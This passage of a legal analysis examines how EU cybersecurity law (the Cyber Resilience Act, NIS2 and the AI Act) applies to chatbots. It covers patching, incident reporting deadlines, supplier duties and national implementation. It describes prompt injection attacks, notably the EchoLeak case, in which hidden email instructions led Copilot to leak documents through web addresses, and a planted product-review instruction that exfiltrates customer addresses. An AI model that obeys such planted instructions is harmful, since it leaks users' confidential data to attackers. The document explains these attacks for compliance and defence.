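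The duty to fix vulnerabilities "without delay" depends on the risk they pose. Sorena AI's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Vulnerability Handling* (2026) reports the Commission's view that manufacturers need not issue a patch for every vulnerability. A chatbot's maker can often switch off a tool within minutes or add a filter within days, while retraining may take weeks. The Act does not define a security update, but a server change that reduces the risk for every user should count as one, because the remote processing is part of the product.

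The Act requires vendors to keep security updates separate from new features where technically feasible. This is easier to do with a filter than with retraining. A vendor that includes a security fix only in its next, more capable model should be able to explain why it could not release the fix earlier.

Manufacturers may stop fixing an old version if users can move to the latest one free of charge and without additional costs. SCHUTZWERK notes that new hardware counts as an additional cost, while ordinary testing and configuration do not. A chatbot that runs on the vendor's server can usually meet this condition. An app that runs a model on the user's own laptop may not, if the new model needs more memory than the laptop has. The duties last for the whole support period, which is at least five years unless people will use the product for less time. If a developer rents a model, the supplier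 may retire it long before then, and the developer would need a replacement.

Manufacturers must also test the product's security effectively and regularly. The Commission's final guidance has a new section on this duty. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, manufacturers must regularly review whether newly identified threats or vulnerabilities require changes to their existing tests. For a model, this means keeping a collection of attacks, adding new ones as researchers publish them, and running each many times because the model's answers vary. The manufacturer should rerun the whole collection after retraining, since an old weakness can return.

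The duty to publish fixed vulnerabilities is designed for cases where an update removes the flaw. Manufacturers may sometimes delay publication until users have had time to install the update, but a fix on a server reaches users immediately, so there is soon no need to wait for them. If retraining has only made the attack less likely to succeed, however, a detailed description could still help attackers. The manufacturer could describe the flaw's effect and the affected versions without publishing the text of the successful prompts.

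A manufacturer's policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure should state which model behaviours the security team will investigate. When OpenAI started its bug bounty programme in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and directed reports of them to a separate form. A company may still decline to pay for such reports, but it cannot ignore one that reveals a vulnerability in a covered product.

The last two duties concern distributing updates, which is simple when the fix is made on the server. The manufacturer must also send users advice with each update. This advice still matters for a chatbot, because a user whose conversation leaked may need to change a password she typed into it.

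### When a fix creates a new product

A change made after a product reaches the market is a substantial modification if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements in Part I of Annex I, or changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. The manufacturer must then treat the product as new and assess its conformity again. A chatbot app that was on the market before 11 December 2027 is exempt from all of the Act's requirements except reporting, but it loses that exemption if it is substantially modified on or after that date.

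Security updates are not usually substantial modifications. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance says an update is one if it takes the product beyond its intended purpose or creates risks the original assessment did not foresee, for example by materially changing data flows or adding an interface that outsiders can reach. SCHUTZWERK says the amount of changed code is irrelevant, so even a small feature such as a persistent login may count as a substantial modification. A chatbot's maker could apply these tests roughly as follows.

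| Change | Is it a security update? | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| A filter on the maker's server blocks outside links | Yes | Probably not |
| A filter sends every conversation to another company for checking | Yes | Possibly, because conversations now go to an outside company |
| The maker retrains the model to resist planted instructions | Yes | Usually not, if the purpose stays the same and tests find no new risks |
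| A new model can also browse the web and make payments | Perhaps in part | Very probably, unless the original assessment covered these abilities |

If the manufacturer says in its first risk assessment that it expects to retrain the model every few months, and explains how it will test each version, later retraining is less likely to create an unforeseen risk. But the manufacturer cannot sensibly cover every future ability, because the assessment would then contain little about the actual product.

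### What starts the reporting clock

Article 14 applies when there is an actively exploited vulnerability in the product or a severe incident. The Act defines an incident as severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. An incident is also severe if it has led or could lead to malicious code in the product or in a user's systems. The recitals give the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel for security updates. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be someone who secretly alters the model's weights or the system prompt on the vendor's server.

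A severe incident need not involve a malicious actor. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. If this happened today in a covered app, there would be no actively exploited vulnerability, but the manufacturer would have to consider whether the leak was a severe incident. The wording of Article 14 is broad enough to include it, but the recitals suggest a narrower category of incidents that affect how the manufacturer develops, produces or maintains the product, so it is uncertain whether the leak would qualify.

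The deadlines below come from Article 14 and appear in *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
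| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Within one month after the 72-hour notification |

The factsheet describes a reportable vulnerability as one that a malicious actor is known to be "currently" exploiting, but the Act's definition also includes exploitation that has ended. A chatbot vendor can stop an attack on its server within an hour, but it must still report the vulnerability.

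A manufacturer becomes "aware" when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that exploitation or a severe incident has occurred. It must assess suspicious signs without delay, so it cannot postpone the reporting deadline by leaving a complaint unread. Lewis Silkin notes that this test matches practice under NIS2 and the EU's data protection law. According to SCHUTZWERK, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) gave two examples of events that need not be reported. The first is a published attack method that nobody has seen used, because publication does not prove active exploitation. The second is a ransomware attack on a customer that cannot affect the product's security, which is not automatically a severe incident.

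Reliable evidence may be hard to find when the flaw is in a model. An injected instruction looks like ordinary text, and the only trace may be a conversation that the vendor has deleted or promised not to read. A vendor that keeps few records protects its users' privacy but may never be certain enough to report. Vendors could record which tools the model used and which outside addresses it produced, without keeping whole conversations.

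A maker that already knew about a flaw must still report its exploitation if it first learns of the exploitation on or after 11 September 2026. For example, a developer that has known since 2023 that its chatbot follows planted instructions must report the first malicious use it discovers from that date. The duty does not apply if the maker knew before then that attackers were exploiting the flaw. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the reporting duty also continues after the support period ends.

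Manufacturers must tell affected users about the vulnerability or incident and, where necessary, what they can do about it. Where appropriate, manufacturers must tell all users. If a manufacturer doesn't do this in time, a CSIRT may inform users itself. If an attack exposed conversations in the furniture shop's app, the shoppers would have to be told as well as the shop, because they typed in their addresses.

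Ruohonen and Timmers (2024), in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, compare the EU's reporting trigger to the similar American concept of "known exploited vulnerabilities", which the US cybersecurity agency lists publicly. The American list mainly shows organisations what to patch first, while the European reports go to authorities, possibly before a patch exists.

The maximum fine for breaching Article 14 or the requirements in Annex I is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jones Day (2026). Authorities may not fine micro and small enterprises just for missing the 24-hour deadline. It is doubtful whether authorities can impose the Act's fines on anyone yet, because Article 71 makes the reporting article apply early but not the article on penalties. On a literal reading, the fines begin in December 2027.

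### Flaws in a bought-in model

Many chatbot developers use the same few models, so a flaw in one model can affect hundreds of products. The guidance does not require every developer to report it. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a manufacturer must report an actively exploited flaw in a third-party component only if the flaw is exploitable in its own product and somebody has exploited it there. SCHUTZWERK divides this into three questions: whether the product contains the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach that code, and whether anyone is exploiting it in the product.

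Suppose two apps include the same open-weight model, which is vulnerable to planted instructions. One app reads incoming email, so anybody can send it a malicious sentence. The other only translates text that the user types, so it is much harder for outsiders to reach the model. If criminals exploit this flaw in the email app, its maker must report it. The translation app's maker doesn't have to report unless it finds that the flaw has been exploited in its own product, but it must still assess the flaw and deal with any risk to its users.

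Manufacturers must also tell whoever makes or maintains the component, through that company's reporting channel if it has one. They may skip this if they can confirm that the maintainer already knows, if the component no longer has a maintainer, or if they no longer rely on the original maintainer for fixes. The last exception might cover a developer that has retrained an open-weight model and now maintains its own version. Telling the original publisher would still be useful, since other developers may have the same problem.

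A model that a developer rents over the internet may not be a component of the developer's app, because the app contains only the code that calls the model. But if an attack on the model also exploits how the app passes text or grants access to tools, the flaw is partly in the app, and the developer could have to report it.

### ENISA's platform in its first three months

Manufacturers report through the Single Reporting Platform, which ENISA runs and which opened on 11 September 2026. The manufacturer chooses the coordinating CSIRT, normally the one in the member state where it mainly makes decisions about its products' cybersecurity. That CSIRT and ENISA receive the notification at the same time, and the CSIRT forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited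 vulnerabilities* that a manufacturer may have to resubmit the notification if it chooses the wrong CSIRT.

Forwarding the details of an unfixed model flaw could be dangerous, because one attack may work on many companies' chatbots. In particularly exceptional circumstances, the receiving CSIRT may delay forwarding the notification, including at the manufacturer's request. ENISA then receives only partial information until the CSIRT releases the rest.

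Registration takes a few minutes, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October 2026. A company's representative can submit up to twenty notifications before the CSIRT has verified their link with the company. The platform is available only in English and has no programming interface, so staff must type each notification into a web form. If the platform is down, manufacturers must submit the notification once it is back, although they may contact the CSIRT directly in an urgent case.

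A company's next report after the early warning is legally due 72 hours after it became aware of the problem, but the platform displays a deadline 48 hours after the early warning. A company that sends its warning quickly may therefore see its next report marked as overdue while it still has time. ENISA plans to calculate the deadline from awareness in a later release. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the platform at launch did not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so manufacturers need their own records to prove that they reported on time.

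The platform does not yet accept voluntary reports of unexploited vulnerabilities and near misses. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, ENISA had expected to accept them after 11 September but has postponed them to a later phase with no date. This limits what authorities can learn about chatbots, because researchers often demonstrate prompt injection before anyone finds a criminal using it.

The sources discussed here do not show whether anyone has reported a chatbot flaw. ENISA's questions and answers contain no count of notifications, and its first trend report is due only by September 2028. The October update added advice on cancelling a notification submitted by mistake, which suggests that some manufacturers had needed it. On 1 December 2026, the technology news site heise online reported that, according to a German government review, the reporting process was running but problems remained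 with testing bodies and capacity. A month earlier, the German law that would make the BSI the supervisor, with 141 new posts, was still a draft, according to *Cyberresilienz-Gesetz* (Seyfferth, 2026).

### EchoLeak on today's clock

EchoLeak was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's emails and company documents. An attacker could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a question, the assistant might retrieve that email and follow the instructions. It could then put confidential information into a web address that the user's software loaded automatically, which would send the information to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

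Researchers at Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and described it publicly in June, after Microsoft had fixed it on its servers. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. The attack relied on the model following planted text, but it also had to get past filters and restrictions on outside links, so Microsoft could stop it without making the model immune to prompt injection.

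If researchers found the same flaw in a covered Copilot app today and nobody had exploited it, Article 14 would not require Microsoft to report it, however serious it was. From December 2027, Microsoft would have to fix such a flaw without delay, and it might struggle to justify taking about five months unless it had reduced the risk in the meantime.

Now suppose criminals have exploited the flaw. On Monday 7 December 2026, a customer's security team sees fragments of internal documents in web addresses and tells Microsoft. Microsoft's engineers investigate and, at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, connect the fragments to an outsider's email. They are now reasonably certain that exploitation has occurred, so the reporting period begins. Neither the customer, which owns the mailbox, nor Microsoft, which runs the servers, gave the attacker permission.

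Microsoft must send the early warning by 3 p.m. on Wednesday and the fuller notification by 3 p.m. on Friday. If it sends the early warning at 9 p.m. on Tuesday, the platform will show the next deadline as 9 p.m. on Thursday, eighteen hours too early. The fuller notification must describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack, what Microsoft has done, and what users can do. Microsoft must also inform the affected customers, who may need to search their records for other leaks.

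If Microsoft blocks the outside addresses on Thursday, a mitigating measure is available and the final report is due by 24 December, even if engineers need until spring to make the model itself more resistant. The report would then describe a successful mitigation and a weakness that still exists in some form. If no mitigating measure existed, the final report would not yet be due, although the CSIRT could ask for an interim one.

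### Selling a chatbot with known flaws

From 11 December 2027, point 2(a) of Part I of Annex I requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Read literally, this could exclude almost every useful chatbot. Developers know that language models sometimes follow planted instructions even after retraining, and attackers can exploit this in practice. An app whose chatbot reads email and can send messages would therefore have a known exploitable vulnerability when it reached the market.

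According to the Commission, compliance depends on risk. The requirement applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable", so a manufacturer must consider what an attacker could do with the particular product. An injected instruction might produce a bad recipe if the chatbot only suggests recipes, but it could empty an account if the chatbot can make payments. The maker of a chatbot that can make payments needs controls outside the model, such as a fixed list of permitted recipients and a confirmation screen that the model cannot bypass.

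SCHUTZWERK explains that, in the risk assessment, manufacturers must measure the remaining risk against an appropriate level of security for the product, its users and its foreseeable uses. Cost, commercial strategy and the company's own tolerance for risk are not sufficient reasons to leave a risk in place. A vague warning such as "operate in trusted networks only" cannot replace a login on a control panel. By the same reasoning, a notice telling users not to share secrets with a chatbot cannot replace access controls when the product is meant to search their private documents.

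It also matters what "known" refers to. General knowledge that prompt injection exists is different from knowledge of a reproducible attack that makes a particular app reveal a customer's files. A manufacturer plainly knows about such an attack once its testers have found it or an outsider has reported it. But the manufacturer cannot use this distinction as an excuse not to test, because it must assess risks before sale and test regularly afterwards.

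Sorena AI reports that, in the Commission's view, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities applies when a product is placed on the market, and separate handling duties cover flaws discovered later. If researchers publish a new attack a week after a chatbot app is released, the app does not retroactively become unlawful, but its maker must deal with the attack according to the risk.

On this reading, a chatbot app can meet the requirement, but its maker cannot simply rely on the model to behave well. The maker should block the specific attacks it knows about, limit what an unknown attack could achieve, and be able to show why the remaining risk is acceptable. This interpretation fits the Act's wording better than a ban on every model that someone can manipulate. Authorities still face difficult judgments, because the Act sets no acceptable success rate for prompt injection. The maker of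 an app with unrestricted access to email, files and payments may be barred from selling it in that form.

### Certificates in a world of automated attackers

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, July 2026) argues that the requirement has a deeper problem. The paper concerns AI agents that find and exploit flaws in other products. It explicitly excludes prompt injection and the security of AI products themselves, so applying its argument to chatbots requires a further inference.

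The paper identifies four assumptions behind the Act: finding flaws takes scarce human skill, a product's exploitable flaws are knowable when it goes on sale, exploitation is distinct enough to notice, and fixes keep pace with discoveries. Mayoral-Vilches thinks the Act can still work if only the first fails, because manufacturers can decide which of many reported flaws to fix first. If the other three fail, a company can follow every procedure and still have a certificate that is out of date within days. An attacker's new tool can make an unchanged product easy to exploit, but it triggers no new assessment because the product itself has not been modified.

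The paper cites a collection of 3,549 vulnerabilities matched with methods of exploiting them, in which the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. It also cites a 2024 test in which an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of fifteen real vulnerabilities when it had their public descriptions, but only 7% without them. Current models are much more capable, so manufacturers can take little comfort from the 7% figure.

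The argument applies unevenly to chatbots. An attacker can use one model to generate thousands of variations of a planted instruction and try them on another, so a previously unknown flaw may become easy to find within a day. Planted instructions could also become so common on the web that manufacturers struggle to tell which attacks are reportable. But a chatbot vendor can change a filter on its server for all users within hours, while a robot may wait months for an update.

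The paper's description of the Act is also open to objection, because the assessment before sale is only one part of the law and the handling duties continue throughout the support period. In its guidance, the Commission expects manufacturers to revise their tests when new threats appear. This only partly answers the complaint that the Act takes no account of attackers' growing abilities, because buyers see the same CE mark before and after those abilities improve.

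Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous assessment, in which defensive agents repeatedly test products and help repair them. In tests, such a system cut the share of attack goals achieved by an offensive agent from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robot lawn mower. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops the defensive system, and two robots are a narrow basis for changing European product law. Continuous testing still suits chatbots well, because their makers can attack the live service and change its defences without waiting for users to install anything. The existing duty to test regularly already gives them a reason to do so, even if the certificate still reflects an assessment of the product as it was on the day it went on sale.

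## When NIS2 binds companies that run or use chatbots

A company whose chatbot runs only in a browser usually has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, because that law covers products and a website is not one. The company may still have duties under NIS2, which regulates organisations rather than products. That depends on its line of business, its size and, in practice, whether its country has passed a law implementing NIS2. It doesn't matter whether anyone installs the chatbot or whether model weights are computer code.

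### Sectors and sizes

NIS2 (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) covers 18 sectors, listed in two annexes. Annex I includes energy, transport, banking, health, public administration and digital infrastructure. Annex II includes food, chemicals, postal services, parts of manufacturing and "digital providers". Neither annex mentions chatbots or language models, so a chatbot company has duties under NIS2 only if it fits a category that legislators wrote for another kind of business.

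An organisation in a listed sector normally comes under NIS2 if it is at least medium-sized. It is medium-sized if it has 50 staff, or if its annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. It is large if it has 250 staff, or if its turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet exceeds €43 million. Companies normally have to include the staff and finances of linked firms, so a chatbot start-up with 20 staff may qualify if a large group owns it. NIS2 applies to some organisations regardless of size, such as central government bodies, but it covers local government only if the member state has chosen to include it.

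Large organisations in Annex I are "essential" entities, and most of the others are "important" ones. The *NIS2 Guide* from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre classes cloud providers as essential, important or out of scope according to their size. Essential and important entities have the same basic duties, but authorities may inspect an essential entity at random, while they act against an important one only after some sign that it has broken the rules. The maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher.

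### Whether a hosted model is a cloud service

Cloud computing is the NIS2 category most likely to cover a company that sells access to a model. Article 6 defines a cloud service as one that lets customers administer "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources" on demand and gives them broad remote access to it.

Recital 33 of NIS2 explains the terms in this definition. The resources can be software and applications as well as servers and storage. Administration is on demand if customers can obtain computing capacity without anyone at the provider having to act. A pool is scalable and elastic if the provider can enlarge or shrink it as demand changes, and shareable if many customers use the same equipment while the provider processes each customer's data separately.

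A hosted model for developers fits NIS2's description of a cloud computing service well. A developer can open an account and send ten questions a day or ten million without speaking to anyone. The vendor spreads the work over its machines, and one processor may serve many customers at once. Some vendors also let customers reserve capacity or retrain a model on their own examples, which is even closer to administering computing resources. Recital 33 also includes software as a service, whose customers do not control the machines. This weakens the objection a vendor could raise that its customers lack such control and buy text rather than computing.

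Finished chatbots are harder to classify. A business version is ordinary software as a service, since an administrator typically adds staff accounts, connects company documents and decides how long the vendor keeps conversations. Someone who types a question into a free consumer chatbot administers almost nothing. If typing a question counted as administration, nearly every large website would be a cloud service, and legislators would have had little reason to list search engines and social networks separately. A consumer chatbot is therefore probably not a cloud service by itself. But its vendor often sells a hosted model too, and Article 21 covers all the systems an entity uses for its operations or services.

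NIS2's definition of cloud computing may surprise companies that have never thought of themselves as cloud providers. *When is a cloud also legally a cloud?*, published by BvD, a German association of data protection officers, says that people in Germany and elsewhere long understood the cloud as shared, flexible capacity that a customer rents from an outside data centre. The article suggests that this view may need to change under NIS2.

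The furniture shop does not become a cloud provider by displaying a vendor's chatbot, because it gives shoppers no computing resources to administer. A company that only publishes an open-weight model for download is not a cloud provider either, since it runs nothing for the model's users.

National authorities use the directive's categories in their guidance. For example, NCSC-FI's *Digital infrastructure, digital services and ICT services* lists cloud and data centre providers among the companies that Finland's cybersecurity centre supervises. A model vendor still has to decide whether it is such a provider. Outsiders cannot easily check this decision, because Article 27 gives national authorities, but not the public, access to ENISA's registry of cloud providers, search engines and similar companies.

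### Search engines, data centres and managed services

A chatbot that searches the web may count as an online search engine. *OpenAI's cybersecurity is probably regulated by NIS*, a LessWrong forum post by a self-described non-lawyer, argued this about ChatGPT under the older NIS rules of the EU and the UK. ChatGPT searches the web on request and provides links, as a search engine does. The post excluded Anthropic's Claude, which could not browse the web at the time but has since gained web search. It said it was less clear whether developer access to Claude was a cloud service.

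NIS2's definition of a search engine fits chatbots better than the older one quoted in the post, which required a search engine to return links. Under NIS2, the results can be in any format, but users must be able to search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject. The Danish Agency for Digital Government reproduces this definition in its guidance. ChatGPT allows such searches, but a chatbot that searches only a furniture shop's catalogue does not.

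On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms. ChatGPT had a reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, and the threshold is 45 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think that the decision could have far-reaching implications for the EU's rulebook.

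The designation may affect how NIS2 applies, but it does not settle the question. The two laws describe what a search engine does in almost the same words, so OpenAI would find it difficult to argue that ChatGPT is a search engine under only one of them.

A company's category also affects whether it is an essential or important entity. Search engines are in Annex II, so even the largest is normally only an important entity, while a large cloud provider is essential because cloud providers are in Annex I. OpenAI runs ChatGPT and also sells hosted models to developers, so it would be an essential entity if those models count as a cloud service.

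The data centre category covers companies that house and run computing equipment as a service. Recital 35 excludes a company's own data centre if the company uses it only for its own purposes. A model vendor would therefore fall into this category only if it also rented space or machines to others.

A managed service provider helps to install, run or maintain other organisations' IT systems, on their premises or remotely. An agency that sets up and maintains a hospital's chatbot fits this definition, but one that only writes the program and hands it over probably does not.

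### Which country supervises a vendor

Hospitals and most other organisations come under the authorities of the country where they are established. Cloud providers, search engines and managed service providers also have a single supervising country, even if they have customers in all 27 member states. This is the country where the company mainly makes its decisions about cybersecurity risks. If it makes them outside the EU, or the location is unclear, the supervising country is the one where it carries out its cybersecurity operations. If that is also unclear, it is the one where the company has the most employees.

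A vendor with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in one of the member states where it offers its service, and that state then supervises it. If the vendor appoints nobody, any member state where it offers the service may take legal action against it.

OpenAI provides ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area through an Irish company, as ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reported. If OpenAI makes its security decisions in California, its supervisor would depend on where in the EU it carries out security operations or employs the most people. That may well be Ireland, which in late August 2026 had still not passed the law needed to impose NIS2's newer and stricter duties. A vendor there might still have duties under Ireland's rules for the earlier NIS Directive, which also covered cloud services and search engines.

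### Security measures and vulnerability handling

Article 21 requires essential and important entities to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to their systems. These must include at least ten kinds, among them incident handling, backups, access control, staff training and supply chain security. Managers must approve and oversee the measures and attend training, and member states must make it possible to hold managers liable if the organisation breaks the rules.

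Article 21 also requires secure development and maintenance, "including vulnerability handling and disclosure". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out the details for cloud providers, search engines and other digital companies. These companies must scan for vulnerabilities at planned intervals and address any critical to their operations without undue delay. If a vulnerability's potential impact justifies it, they must draw up and carry out a plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise, they must record why no remedy is necessary.

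NIS2 defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an "ICT product" or an "ICT service". A browser-only chatbot's tendency to follow planted instructions can therefore be a vulnerability under NIS2, even though the chatbot is not a product. The rule about plans and records suits this flaw reasonably well because it allows for vulnerabilities that have no complete fix.

NIS2 requires the vendor to report an attack's effect on its services only if that effect is serious enough. The vendor does not have to report the flaw itself, even if attackers are exploiting it. Article 30 also lets anyone voluntarily report near misses and threats, so a vendor that blocks a new kind of prompt injection can still warn its CSIRT.

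### What makes an incident significant

Under NIS2, an incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. It is significant if it causes or could cause severe operational disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The organisation must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification, the same deadlines that apply to severe incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act. Where appropriate, it must also tell its customers if the incident is likely to affect the service they receive.

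The Commission has set numerical thresholds for applying these general terms to cloud providers. The main criteria, from Articles 3 and 7 of the implementing regulation, are below, and meeting any one of them is enough. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, explains the rule on financial loss, and Advisera's *Article 7* also gives the rules specific to cloud services.

| Event | When it is significant |
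|---|---|
| Complete outage | It lasts more than 30 minutes |
| Limited availability | It affects more than 5% of EU users or more than 1 million, whichever is smaller, for more than an hour |
| Compromised data, apparently through malicious action | Always, with no minimum number of users |
| Compromised data from any cause | It affects more than 5% of EU users or more than 1 million, whichever is smaller |
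| Direct financial loss to the provider | It exceeds or could exceed €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower |
| Theft of the provider's trade secrets | Always |
| Harm to a person | It causes or could cause death or considerable damage to health |

The rule on trade secrets would normally cover stolen model weights, provided that the vendor had kept them secret.

Suppose a vendor's hosted model counts as a cloud service and has 400,000 users in the EU. At 10:00 a faulty update cuts off 30,000 of them, and engineers restore the service at 11:20. The vendor must report the incident because more than 5% of its EU users (20,000 people) were without the service for more than an hour. If the engineers had restored it by 10:50, the outage would not have met this criterion. If the update had stopped the model for everyone, the incident would have become significant just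 after 10:30.

For a vendor with 40 million EU users, 5% would be 2 million, so the smaller threshold of 1 million applies. An hour-long fault that affects 2.5% of its users reaches that threshold. Vendors must count customers who have a contract and people who use the service and are "associated with" business customers. A hospital's staff clearly belong in the second group, but it is less clear whether the furniture shop's customers do. The answer could greatly change a vendor's user counts.

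Under the regulation's recitals, a service has limited availability if it is much slower than usual or has lost some of its functions, so a chatbot that still answers but can no longer search the web may qualify. An emergency fix could therefore create a reportable incident. If a vendor switches off web search for two hours to stop an attack, it restricts the service for everyone who uses that function. The regulation exempts scheduled maintenance, but this exemption is unlikely to cover an unplanned shutdown.

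Suppose a medium-sized vendor hosts customer service chatbots for several companies, with 200,000 EU users in total. An attacker carries out a prompt injection by writing an instruction into a product review, and a chatbot that reads the review sends the names and addresses of forty customers to an outside server. The leak affects only 0.02% of users, far below the 5% reporting threshold, but the vendor must still report it because someone apparently acted maliciously.

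If the model had instead confused several orders and shown the same forty addresses to the wrong customers, the effect on those forty customers may have been much the same, but no attacker would have been involved and the leak would be too small to meet the data criteria. EU data protection law might still require a report to the privacy regulator.

A prompt injection can be a significant incident even if no data leaks. Malicious interference with data integrity counts the same as a breach of confidentiality, so an attack that makes a chatbot display a false payment address could qualify. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot to obtain forbidden text for herself normally compromises nobody's data or service, so there is usually no incident to report.

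The Commission set a minimum number of affected users for other data breaches, but not in the rule on malicious action. Taken literally, that rule could require a large vendor to report every planted email that extracts even one user's data. That seems excessive for a law about significant incidents, but given the omission, a vendor would be unwise to assume that a minimum applies.

Search engines have similar criteria, but with no minimum duration for outages. If NIS2 treats ChatGPT as a search engine, the limit would be 1 million users, well under 1% of its reported EU total.

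### Hospitals and banks that rely on a chatbot

An organisation can have NIS2 duties for a chatbot it uses, even if the chatbot's vendor is too small to have any. For example, a large hospital is an essential entity, so if it uses a chatbot that books appointments and can read patients' records, the chatbot is one of the systems it must protect.

Article 21 requires the hospital to consider the vulnerabilities specific to each direct supplier and the overall quality of the supplier's products and security practices, including how it develops software. The direct supplier here is the chatbot vendor, but the underlying model may come from another company that supplies the vendor, so the hospital has to ask the vendor how it manages that company. In the Netherlands, managers of care organisations are now responsible for their suppliers' cybersecurity as well as their own, according to Skipr's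 *Langverwachte Cyberbeveiligingswet nu van kracht* (2026).

NIS2 gives the hospital no direct power over the vendor, so it must obtain what it needs by contract. The implementing regulation lists terms that cloud providers and other digital companies should, where appropriate, include in contracts with their own suppliers. The list does not bind hospitals, but it is a good starting point for one. It includes:

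- prompt notice of incidents that put the customer's systems at risk;
- a duty to handle vulnerabilities that create such a risk;
- the right to audit the supplier or receive audit reports;
- conditions for subcontractors, which for a chatbot would usually include the model company;
- the return and deletion of data when the contract ends.

For a chatbot, the hospital should also ask for a contract term requiring notice before the vendor changes the model, because a new version may respond differently to planted instructions. It should see the results of prompt injection tests on the configuration it will use. It also needs a record of which patient files the chatbot opened, and a way for its own staff to cut off the chatbot's access to them immediately.

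The hospital uses the general test in Article 23 and any national criteria, not the numerical thresholds for cloud services. If the chatbot fails for two hours while staff take bookings by telephone, the disruption is probably not severe. A leak of patient records could easily cause considerable damage to patients and would then be reportable. The hospital's 24 hours start when it becomes aware of the incident, so it does not miss its deadline merely because the vendor told it late, although patients are unprotected in the meantime.

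A hospital can often set terms for a small vendor, which may then receive similar demands from many customers. The hospital can rarely change a large model company's standard contract, but it can choose another supplier or limit what the chatbot can access. Limiting access is usually the more dependable protection, since a contract term cannot stop a model from following instructions planted in text it reads.

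For banks and most other financial companies, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) replaces these NIS2 duties. ISACA's *Resilience and Security in Critical Sectors* points out that DORA also affects these companies' outside suppliers.

### National laws and the January 2026 proposals

Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and few met the deadline. On 8 July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice and asked it to impose a lump sum and daily penalties on each, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*.

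The Dutch senate had approved the country's NIS2 law only the day before, and it took effect on 15 August (Gemeente.nu, *Cyberbeveiligingswet en Wet weerbaarheid kritieke entiteiten treden op 15 augustus in werking*, 2026). Two days earlier, only 2,942 of the estimated 8,000 to 10,000 Dutch organisations within its scope, roughly a third, had registered (Monterie, *Helft organisaties mist deadline registratie Cyberbeveiligingswet (NIS2)*, 2026). A hospital or software company can be subject to NIS2 without noticing, and this seems especially likely for a chatbot vendor that fits no obvious category.

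France's National Assembly adopted its NIS2 bill in November 2026, with the aim that organisations comply by the end of 2028 (Musset, 2026, *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations*). Before the vote, Loupia (2026) explained in *Projet de loi NIS 2* that the bill would let the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, make an organisation tell its customers about a cyberattack, or announce the attack itself. Ireland's bill was still going through parliament on 24 August, when TechCentral.ie's *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay* (2026) reported that the country could face sanctions of about €2.8 million plus daily penalties.

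While these states were still catching up, the Commission proposed amending NIS2 on 20 January 2026, as part of a cybersecurity package that also included a revised Cybersecurity Act. According to the European Commission's *Directive Proposal for simplification measures and alignment with the Cybersecurity Act* (2026), the amendments would simplify the rules on which country supervises a company, streamline the collection of data on ransomware and give ENISA a stronger role in coordinating supervision across borders. They complement a separate plan for a single reporting point. *European Commission proposes targeted amendments to NIS2 to simplify compliance*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, adds that the Commission wants to clarify the directive's scope and harmonise the technical measures companies must take.

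For chatbot vendors, a clearer scope would be the most useful of these changes if it settled when a hosted model is a cloud service. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the amendments before member states can write them into their own laws. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, still lists the 27 December 2022 version as the current consolidated text of NIS2.

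## AI Act incident reports and their overlap with cybersecurity reports

Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 cover security problems, such as an exploited flaw or a service that loses data. AI Act reports mostly cover harm. The AI Act may therefore require a report when a chatbot's wrong answer puts a patient in hospital, even though nobody attacked the chatbot. It may not require one if an attacker exploits a flaw without seriously harming anyone.

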